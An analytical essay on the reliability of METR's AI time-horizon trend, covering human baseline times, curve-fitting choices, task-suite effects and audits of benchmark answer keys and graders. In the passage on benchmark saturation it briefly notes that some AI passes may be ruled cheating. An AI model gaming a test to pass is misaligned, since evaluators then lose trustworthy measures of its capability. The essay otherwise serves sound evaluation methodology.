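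If the annotators' estimates leave out the time an outsider needs to find their way around the code, they would exaggerate the rate of progress. Suppose this takes 30 minutes, however small the fix. A problem estimated at four minutes then takes the outsider 34 minutes, more than eight times the estimate, while one estimated at four hours takes four and a half hours, only an eighth more. An AI system that advances from the first problem to the second has improved 60-fold by the annotators' estimates, or 5.9 doublings, but only about eightfold by the outsider's times, or 3.0 doublings. The estimates therefore make progress look about twice as fast as the outsider's times do, which is close to the gap between SWE-bench and METR's own tasks. The 30 minutes is invented, but any fixed time for getting started would distort the trend in this direction.

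Defenders of the chart often note that other benchmarks show similar exponential growth. Witkin replied, in a comment at Transformer, which published his article, that annotators also guessed many of the human times on those benchmarks, so the errors are correlated. SWE-bench is one such benchmark. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence when their human times are guessed in the same way.

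### Recomputing the chart with uncertain human times

METR's standard calculation treats each human time as exactly known. In November, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and gave each task a range of plausible times. The ranges account for how few people succeeded, the failed attempts that METR ignores, and METR's use of estimates for tasks where no human succeeded. The reanalysis carries this uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

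The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours, a working month, takes 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months at four months each. A 10% change in the doubling time would change that by about a month and a half.

The horizons themselves were less stable. Including the random uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by only 14%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. At a four-month doubling time, this increase puts AI six to ten weeks further along than the published chart does. If many of the failures had irrelevant causes, the proper correction is smaller.

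ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, for example because METR's baseliners were unusually slow. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That size seems reasonable, since METR's own figure for a single timed attempt is 1.13 doublings, or a factor of 2.2. The test doesn't show that the times were wrong. Multiplying every time by the same factor can't change the doubling time, but the other variations could have, so it's reassuring that the doubling time held up under those too.

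METR may have timed stronger people on harder tasks, either because it assigned them that way or because only strong engineers finish hard tasks. Suppose the people behind the eight-hour times work 1.5 times as fast as those behind the eight-minute times. The slower group would then need 12 hours for the eight-hour tasks, which would put the two sets of tasks 6.5 doublings apart instead of 5.9. Correcting for this would make progress look faster, with a published doubling time of 4 months becoming about 3.6. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

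### Inferring human time from AI performance

If timing people is so expensive, it's tempting to work backwards from what AI systems find difficult. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together from passes and failures. Their model can be written as

logit p = s · (θ − d)

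where θ is the AI system's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and s describes how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of success.

The model produces difficulties on an arbitrary scale rather than in hours or minutes. To convert them to human time, Liu and colleagues fit a straight line between d and the logarithm of METR's human time on METR's 170 tasks. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). This lets them estimate a human time for any task that enough AI systems have tried. They apply the conversion to SWE-bench Verified, machine-learning competitions, office work from 44 occupations and hacking challenges.

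To get a trend, Liu and colleagues take the best system in each two-month window and convert its ability into a task length. They find that this horizon doubles about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. They describe this as independent validation of METR's result, but that seems too strong.

The conversion comes from METR's human times, so it inherits their errors. If METR's experts overestimated the long tasks, BRIDGE will overestimate tasks of similar difficulty on every other benchmark, and its doubling time will be wrong in the same direction. Liu and colleagues also use METR's exponential trend to argue that the relationship between difficulty and log human time should be linear. The data do support a linear relationship, but BRIDGE can't provide much of a check on METR's trend or times because it relies on both.

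They do compare their predictions with other human times. The annotations on SWE-bench Verified are unreliable for this purpose, as METR's re-timing showed. The times for the hacking challenges are better because they come from real contests, but each is the time of the first team to solve the challenge, so they reflect the fastest people rather than typical ones.

Difficulty for AI is also an imperfect guide to time for humans. There is very little information for BRIDGE to use in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The METR author notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs with prices attached. The author doesn't know why, since price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours.

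BRIDGE is most useful for putting many benchmarks on a common scale, but it can't supply times for the tasks where METR most needs them. If every system fails a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out hacking challenges that no system had solved.

### Comparing AI with the people METR timed

The time-horizon chart counts an AI system's failures but not those of the baseliners, the people whose completion times it relies on. METR did fit a curve to the baseliners' successes and failures. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, that curve gives people a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on one-month tasks. If a month means 720 hours, these figures put the baseliners' own 50% horizon at roughly one and a half to two hours. GPT-5's horizon at the time was 2.3 hours, already longer than theirs.

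The post argues that this makes METR's fixed 50% standard a strange test of human-level ability, because it requires AI to succeed at half of month-long tasks when skilled people would succeed at 3%. It proposes instead measuring the longest task at which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's baseliners. On this measure, GPT-5's horizon was 4.5 hours, and horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period. Extending both trends gives a one-month horizon in December 2026 on the new measure and in November 2030 on METR's.

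The new horizon is the point where two curves cross. If the AI system has logit p = a₁ − b₁ · log₂(t) and people have logit p = a₂ − b₂ · log₂(t), the curves cross at

log₂(t) = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

Each b describes how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer. As the AI system's b gets closer to the human b, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon approaches infinity.

The point where the curves cross is sensitive to small changes in b₂. With values chosen to resemble GPT-5 and METR's baseliners (a₁ = 3.9, b₁ = 0.55, a₂ = 2.7 and b₂ = 0.40), the curves cross at 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. If b₂ is 0.45 instead, they cross at 2¹² minutes, or about 68 hours. A small change in how often people gave up on long tasks could easily shift b₂ by that much.

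*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a later result from this measure, a horizon of more than 800,000 years. The measure's author concedes that current horizons are quite sensitive to the baselines and that METR needs better ones, but maintains that the date of human-level performance is less sensitive. A stronger human baseline moved that date only from early to late 2026.

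The original post had tried something similar, fitting a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. With METR's actual baseliners, it projected that AI would surpass people at every task length in September 2026. The date moved to December 2026 if people succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, and to April 2027 if they succeeded at 80%. All of these dates depend on extending a human curve from tasks of less than a day to tasks of any length. They also depend on the shape of the growth curve, and the post warns that the statistical evidence for that shape changes with the choice of data points.

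The criticism of the 50% standard seems sounder than the measure proposed to replace it. A fixed success rate is a strange benchmark for "human level" if people can't meet it. But the new measure relies on METR's human success rates, which METR regards as weak evidence because the baseliners had too little incentive to complete long tasks. If many of them gave up, the doubling time of 1.9 months partly reflects how quickly AI is overtaking people who had stopped trying.

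### Tasks too long to time

Better baselines get expensive quickly. If 22% of attempts succeed, METR would need about 14 attempts to get three successful timings of a 16-hour task. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, those attempts would take roughly 220 hours and cost $11,000 to $22,000 at the HCAST rates, before bonuses. A dozen such tasks would take more hours than all the baselines in the 2025 paper combined.

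The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extends the chart into this range. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite. METR finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. For the longest tasks, that conclusion depends on whether estimates of a week's work have the same kind of error as estimates of an hour's. The contractor comparison gives reason for caution, because an estimator who pictures an experienced employee will give a very different number from one who pictures an outsider.

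Some of the new tasks avoid the problem because they are scored on the work itself. One is the evaluation-design task. In another, AI systems scored philosophical arguments, and METR found that they did worse than people. Neither comparison uses the time a person needs for the task, so neither result can be converted into a time horizon.

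## How much do the statistical model and the choice of tasks decide the time horizon?

Even if METR knew exactly how long each task takes humans, it would still have to choose which tasks to include and what curve to fit to them. In his March note for METR, Alexander Barry tried a range of reasonable curves and found that they lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

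### A penalty on the slope

Barry wrote the note after METR found a mistake in its own code. Until 3 March 2026, the code fitted each system's curve by maximizing

C · (log-likelihood) − b²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve predicts the system's passes and failures, b is the slope, and METR had set C to 10. Subtracting b² is a form of regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps a model from fitting noise when data are scarce. This penalty pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that long tasks are no harder than short ones. Barry concedes that there was no good reason to pull the slopes in that direction. METR now sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

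Flattening a curve lengthens the horizon only if the horizon is above the point the curve pivots around. Whatever its slope, the best-fitting curve has to match the system's overall pass rate, so the pivot is in the middle of the tasks that the system sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Suppose the pivot is at 3 hours and the true 50% point is at 12 hours, two doublings higher. If the penalty makes the slope 14% too flat, the distance grows to 2/0.86, or 2.33 doublings, and the horizon becomes 15 hours. Removing the penalty brings it back to 12 hours, a cut of 20%.

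This affects the strongest systems because the suite has few tasks longer than their horizons and none longer than 30 hours, so the pivot falls well below the 50% point. A system with a horizon of a few minutes has plenty of tasks on both sides, so its pivot is close to its horizon and the fix hardly changed the horizon. For the weakest systems, the pivot lies above the horizon, so the penalty had made their horizons slightly too short. The penalty had also lowered 80% horizons for systems of all strengths, because the 80% points generally lie below the pivot.

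An error that lengthens recent horizons but not older ones makes progress look faster than it was, though the effect here is small. Growth from GPT-4's 3.6 minutes to 15 hours takes 8.0 doublings, and growth to 12 hours takes 7.6, a difference of about 4%.

### Other curves

Pulling the slopes towards their average might help even if pulling them towards zero was wrong. Barry tested this by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. His predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, until every system had the same slope. The model with this shared slope had the lowest error of all the models he tried, on both of his measures.

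Individual slopes are unreliable partly because METR's curve overestimates the chance of success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalizes failures where the predicted chance of success was high. The penalty for a failure is three times as large when the predicted chance of success was 99.9% as when it was 90%. A few failures on trivial tasks are therefore enough to flatten the fitted curve.

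Barry showed that improving a model's results can lower its estimated 50% time horizon. When he changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

Several of his alternatives reduce this sensitivity. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so the model always allows at least a 0.5% chance of failure. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly. Others minimize squared errors instead of maximizing likelihood, or use a Weibull model, which treats failure like death in a medical survival study. The methods with the fewest assumptions use no formula and instead average or smooth the pass rates of tasks of similar length.

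The Opus 4.6 horizons below are calculated from the noise-corrected figures in the note and the percentage changes beside them, then rounded to the nearest ten minutes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard, with a separate slope for each system | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all systems | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 40 min |

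Barry found that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across all the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other systems varied less. These estimates all fall within METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, so they don't refute the chart. But most of the alternative methods lower recent 50% horizons, and the one that predicts best lowers them a lot. As a single figure for Opus 4.6, 8 hours is better than 12.

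### A curve that bends

All of the logistic models above assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian took the shared slope as their baseline and relaxed that assumption. Their first model is

logit p = a − b · f(log₂(t))

where a is the ability of the AI system and f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can steepen or flatten but never turn downwards. All 26 systems share the same f, so the whole data set goes into estimating one shape. Barry had also tried a monotone spline, but he gave each system its own, which is probably why it didn't beat the simpler curves.

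The second model gives each of the 228 tasks a latent difficulty, meaning one that nobody observes directly and that the model infers from which systems pass:

d = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

In this model, the chance of success depends on a − b · d. Two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family can be hard or easy together. The model also allows a system's repeated runs on a task to have similar outcomes. If runs were independent, all of a system's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they do 83% of the time, so running a system eight times on one task yields much less information than eight independent runs would.

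To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They evaluated the predictions with four scoring rules, each under three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 combinations. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new models moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems the bent and straight curves nearly coincide, so the new models matter more for interpreting the chart's earlier points than for judging the latest systems.

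The bend is the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and it makes gains in horizon hard to compare. Suppose the slope elsewhere is b = 0.6 per doubling. A tenfold longer horizon is 3.3 doublings, so the system's log-odds of success must rise by 2, enough to lift its pass rate on a given task from 50% to 88%. If the flat stretch has a tenth of that slope, the same tenfold gain needs a rise of only 0.2, enough to lift the pass rate from 50% to 55%. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then take about a tenth of the improvement needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

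Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities, rescaled to match METR's scale. These matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR fits a straight line even where the curve is flat, so its horizons are close to a measure of ability on the suite. This weakens the warning about tenfold jumps. Equal distances on a logarithmic chart of METR's published horizons do correspond to roughly equal gains in ability, but the labels in minutes are inaccurate where the curve bends. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if f isn't straight, METR's estimates are still valuable but "time horizon" is the wrong name for them.

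They don't dispute the exponential trend. None of these models uses release dates in its fit, so the straight line on the chart is an empirical finding.

### Equal steps on the chart

In Nguyen and Fithian's models, a unit of ability is a fixed increase in the log-odds of passing METR's tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI lets us treat such a unit as a fixed increase in capability. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but test scores can only rank people, not measure the gaps between them. For example, a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than one who scores 4. Statistical models that turn scores into abilities don't solve the problem, because the analyst's choice of curve determines how large each gap looks.

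Lewis shows that a system's time horizon, though expressed in real units of time, is close to a simple function of its overall pass rate on METR's suite, with each extra six percentage points doubling the horizon. The same results can therefore look like steady progress when plotted as pass rates and like an explosion when plotted as horizons. Treating capability as proportional to the horizon also leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the step between them would be a bigger advance than everything in AI up to Opus 4.5.

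Lewis suspects that the exponential trend reflects how long tasks take people more than how AI improves. The time someone needs for a task rises sharply as the task approaches the limit of their ability. An exam question that takes a mathematics PhD student an afternoon might take a layperson weeks of study, but few would call the student hundreds of times more able.

One of the 2025 paper's authors made a partial concession in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*. An assistant with twice the horizon needs help half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more code to understand. The author wouldn't be surprised if doubling the horizon sped up work on long tasks by only 1.2 times. So the horizon can double without the system feeling twice as good to users.

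Lewis's argument refutes claims that one system is "twice as capable" as another. It is weaker against a forecast of when AI will pass half of the month-long tasks on a suite like METR's, because that forecast has a definite meaning. But making the forecast still requires extending a trend, and whether the trend is a straight line depends on the scale used.

Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 comes from the makeup of METR's suite, which consists mostly of two collections. SWAA contains 66 software tasks that take seconds, and HCAST contains most of the longer ones. The overall pass rate began to rise faster at around 25%, which is roughly where systems run out of SWAA tasks and start passing HCAST tasks. An HCAST task resembles a chain of small steps that must all succeed, which magnifies small gains in the same way as all-or-nothing scoring. If this is right, the chart would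 have turned upwards at the switch to HCAST tasks even if AI had improved at a constant rate.

This would also explain Barry's odd result with the edited data. A single fitted slope falls between the gentle slope of the SWAA region and the steeper slope of the HCAST region. When all the short tasks are marked as passed, the curve no longer has to be gentle to fit them, so it can steepen and cross 50% earlier. This explanation is unproven. Systems trained to reason step by step also arrived in 2024, and a real acceleration would have appeared at the same place on the chart.

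### Typical tasks and average tasks

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which causes a different problem at higher success rates. An 80% horizon can mean the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which its success rate averages 80% over all tasks of that length.

Suppose a system passes a typical one-hour task 80% of the time. A third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are harder by 2.77 units of log-odds, and a third are easier by the same amount. The system passes the harder tasks 20% of the time and the easier ones 98% of the time, so its average is 66%. The easier tasks raise the average by less than the harder ones lower it, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. For a system that passes the typical task half the time, the three rates are 50%, 6% and 94%, which average 50%. Defining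 the horizon by success on the typical task therefore gives the same 50% horizon as defining it by average success, but a different 80% horizon.

Moss fitted a model with a separate difficulty for each task and found that tasks of similar length varied widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, the resulting 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but 5 minutes when averaged over the variation in difficulty. METR had published 42 minutes. Moss's claim that METR overstated the horizon tenfold rested on the belief that METR was ignoring this variation.

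Researchers at METR replied that their method accounts for this spread in difficulty. METR fits its curve to the results of all the tasks at each length, both easy and hard, so the spread flattens the curve and lowers the 80% point. Moss accepted that it had been wrong to say METR measures performance on typical tasks, but doubted that METR's figure is a proper average either.

Barry agreed with Moss that the average is the right quantity, but his own model had put 80% horizons above METR's, not below them. He suggested that this was because Moss's model counts errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that takes four, the task will look unusually hard for its length. Moss's model uses the same spread of difficulty for every task, whether METR timed it or guessed, so bad guesses widen the spread for all of them.

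The claim of a tenfold overstatement is probably wrong. LOESS, one of the methods in METR's March note, smooths the observed pass rates of tasks of similar length, so it estimates the average directly, without assuming anything about hidden difficulty. Its estimate of the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as that from METR's standard curve. Opus 4.6 is stronger than the systems in Moss's data, but a single version upgrade is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

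### Which growth curve?

Moss's other main finding is better supported. If growth is exponential, the doubling time is about 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which is close to METR's own figure for recent systems. But Moss also tried three other growth curves, and the four curves' scores for predictive accuracy differ by at most about six points, which is too little to choose between them.

This is because any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The main data set starts with systems from around 2023, and over that period a slight bend is smaller than the scatter between systems. Beyond the data, the effect of the bend keeps growing. The exponential and quadratic forecasts are ten months apart for month-long tasks, but more than two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks, a milestone some forecasters have used. For those tasks, the average forecast is July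 2032 with the exponential and December 2029 with the quadratic. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, which means the data contained little information about it.

METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects curves that level off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none. The hyperbola's worse fit also doesn't rule out milder acceleration, such as Moss's power law.

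### From 170 tasks to 228

METR's January revision was an unplanned test of how much the task suite matters. METR drew the 73 new tasks from HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the original paper. Having more long tasks made the estimates less uncertain. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

The effect on the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. The table shows how long it would take to go from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour working month (3.8 doublings) at the doubling times in METR's announcement.

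| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Time to one month, old suite | Time to one month, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 24 months | 25 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 21 months | 16 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 14 months | 11 months |

Changing the task suite moves the forecast by at most five months. Changing the starting year from 2019 to 2024 moves it by about 10 months on the old suite and 14 on the new one. Much of the argument over whether METR's revisions made progress look faster is therefore about the choice of suite, which affects the forecast less than the starting year does.

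The stability of the 2019 trend is also less impressive than it looks, because the old and new versions start from the same three points. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it reused their old horizons. The shorter trends have a similar problem, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 systems and the old and new lines are fitted to somewhat different sets of systems.

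The new doubling time since 2023 differs from the old one by 20% but lies inside the old confidence interval. METR points out that this interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks in the two suites are the same, so a 20% change is more notable than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks. It thinks the new suite is better but accepts that the suite measures something slightly different from the old one.

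### Fourteen tasks

A system's measured horizon can depend on only a few tasks of about that length. During 2025 the best systems had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and the original suite contained only 14 tasks in that range. This is the central point of *How to game the METR plot*, by the pseudonymous shash42 (2025).

If a system passes about half of 14 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is 13 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, the pass rate near the 50% point falls by about 15 points each time task length doubles, so one standard error is nearly a factor of two in the horizon. METR's estimates are more precise than that because the curve also uses results on shorter and longer tasks, but the extra precision depends on how accurate the curve is.

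METR's curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at 59 minutes, though the model passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It passed none of the tasks between two and four hours long, but there were only six of these, mostly from cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such skills for safety reasons. If so, that decision about cybersecurity lowered a number that people read as a measure of general ability.

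METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a developer could also train its model on similar problems, whether or not it had the chart in mind. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers already concentrate on machine learning and cybersecurity, the subjects of most of the 14 tasks, so the chart may track what they train for. It doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately training on similar problems.

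shash42 also argued that METR's formula practically guarantees an exponential trend. That part of the argument didn't survive. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still got exponential growth, and a commenter who used local averages got a similar trend. shash42 then moved towards the view that the choice of curve doesn't matter here. The METR employee's explanation was that task lengths in the suite are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while overall scores improve at a roughly steady rate. This produces an exponential with almost any sensible curve, and it is the same regularity that Lewis later described.

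### Private tasks only

Published tasks might leak into training, so as a check METR dropped them in the March note. About 15% of the tasks in the suite have public prompts and solutions. Removing these changed most systems' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public research-engineering tasks. On one of them Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. On another the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Contamination seems an unlikely explanation, even though the tasks are public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. The RE-Bench tasks also reward repeated optimization, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that in other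 tests too. Barry concludes that a handful of tasks can have this much influence. A system that happens to excel at five long tasks can gain nearly five hours of horizon.

An earlier attempt at the same check shows its limits. After a critic analysed only the private tasks in the original suite, one of the 2025 paper's authors reran the extrapolation on the 32 tasks that counted as fully private under a stricter definition. With the short SWAA tasks added back, horizons doubled about every eight months, close to the published seven. Without SWAA and RE-Bench, the program failed with errors because the trend sloped downwards in some of the random resamples. When the author suppressed those errors, the 80% interval for when AI could do month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

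That interval is wide for two reasons. Going from 170 tasks to 32 makes the error about √(170/32) = 2.3 times as large. The 32 tasks are also too hard for any system before GPT-4, which leaves only about a third of the original time span and multiplies the error in the slope by another factor of three. Together, the two effects make the error in the slope 6.9 times as large, so the rerun neither confirms the published trend nor casts doubt on it. Discarding suspect tasks gives an auditor cleaner data, but may leave too little of it to answer the question.

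### The ceiling

Estimating a time horizon requires failures as well as successes. If a system passed every task in the suite, a longer horizon would always fit its results better than a shorter one, so the best estimate would be infinite. Well before that point, the estimate depends on a few remaining failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the longest task. With so few failures, ruling that some passes were cheating can change the estimate a lot.

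Opus 4.6 was already close to this point. The upper end of its 95% interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. Cotra writes in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the benchmark is nearly saturated and that it is very hard to tell systems apart at this level. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

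The remedy is longer tasks, but they are slow to build, and AI systems may already solve many of them by the time they are ready. METR and the research organization Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a collection of long programming tasks that AI systems had partly saturated before it was finished. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds longer tasks to METR's own suite, but most human times for tasks that long are likely to be estimates. Difficulty also may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again, and that the usual checks on a straight-line model wouldn't detect the change.

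## What happens to scores when answer keys and automatic graders are checked?

Accurate human times and a good curve can't make up for a grader that marks correct work as wrong or wrong work as correct. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found such faults in about a sixth to two-fifths of the items on several well-known benchmarks. Most of the corrections raise scores. The main exception is a study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed its tests. Scores fell by roughly half when only code the maintainers would have merged was counted as correct.

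### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, most of them unpublished. It originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. An AI system submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

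Mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem, but when Epoch AI gave a random subsample a second review, about 1 in 20 needed correcting. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two more repairs in its changelog, both from January 2026. Epoch fixed a fault in the grader by re-marking the old answers, but a fault in a problem statement meant re-running every model that had scored over 10%. Epoch also found a wording mistake in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, which was not the problem its author had meant.

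In May, Epoch AI reported in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the dataset. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrects 135 problems and drops 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The new version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

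That is about eight times the error rate that the human spot check found. The spot check used a random subsample, so it's more likely that the reviewers missed errors than that they happened to draw problems with unusually few. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and a small slip is easy to overlook in a problem that takes an expert hours to solve. A low error rate from a human spot check is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has few errors.

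All scores rose, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, reports that the Tier 4 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from roughly 35% on the old version to 72.5% on the new one.

The corrections alone probably don't explain that jump. Two Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score, which leaves 48 private problems in the old version and 41 in the new one. The old score of 35% is about 17 of 48. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems in the old version, then solved the same 17 again plus all 12 that Epoch repaired, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%, still slightly below the reported score. If it had solved the repaired problems only as often as the sound ones (17 of 29), it would have scored about 59%. The two runs may also have used different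 settings, or GPT-5.5 may have done better the second time by chance.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions with multiple-choice or short answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used one of its agents to compare the official answers with published research, and brought in independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

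Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the exam, then ran its own expert review and revised the paper. It put the error rate for this group of subjects at 18%, or 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and 30% therefore seems to come from how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong. Both figures apply only to part of the exam. The contradicted answers FutureHouse found make up about 4% of all 2,500 questions, and its audit didn't cover subjects such as mathematics.

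The organizers probably made the problem worse by selecting questions that leading AI systems failed, because a question with a wrong answer key almost always passes that filter. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and AI systems fail all of these but only 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 faulty and 190 sound questions pass, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Human review was too light to catch them all. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

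FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set in response. A chemist or biologist who answered all 321 original questions correctly would have scored at most about 70%.

### SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, which creates a different difficulty, because many different programs can correctly fix the same bug. Each SWE-bench problem comes from an issue that the developers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The AI system gets the issue description and the old code, but not the tests. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, which must pass all the tests. The developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work just as well.

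OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later described the set's error rate as relatively low. But by early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting audit. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

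- 49 had tests that insisted on details of the implementation. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.
- 26 had tests for things the description left out. In one, the developers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.
- 7 had other faults.

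The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. That is 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept at least one solution, but they may also accept wrong ones. Because OpenAI audited only problems that models often fail, it could find correct work that the tests reject but was unlikely to find wrong work that they accept. An audit like this can therefore correct scores only upwards. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier check by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite fault, tests too weak to reject some wrong work, in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

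Models passed some of the 82 faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If models had always failed the faulty problems, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the leader's 80.9% would mean that it had solved 97% of the sound ones, which would explain why progress had slowed. A model that scores 80% has solved 96% of the sound problems if it passed none of the faulty ones, but only 88% if it passed 31.

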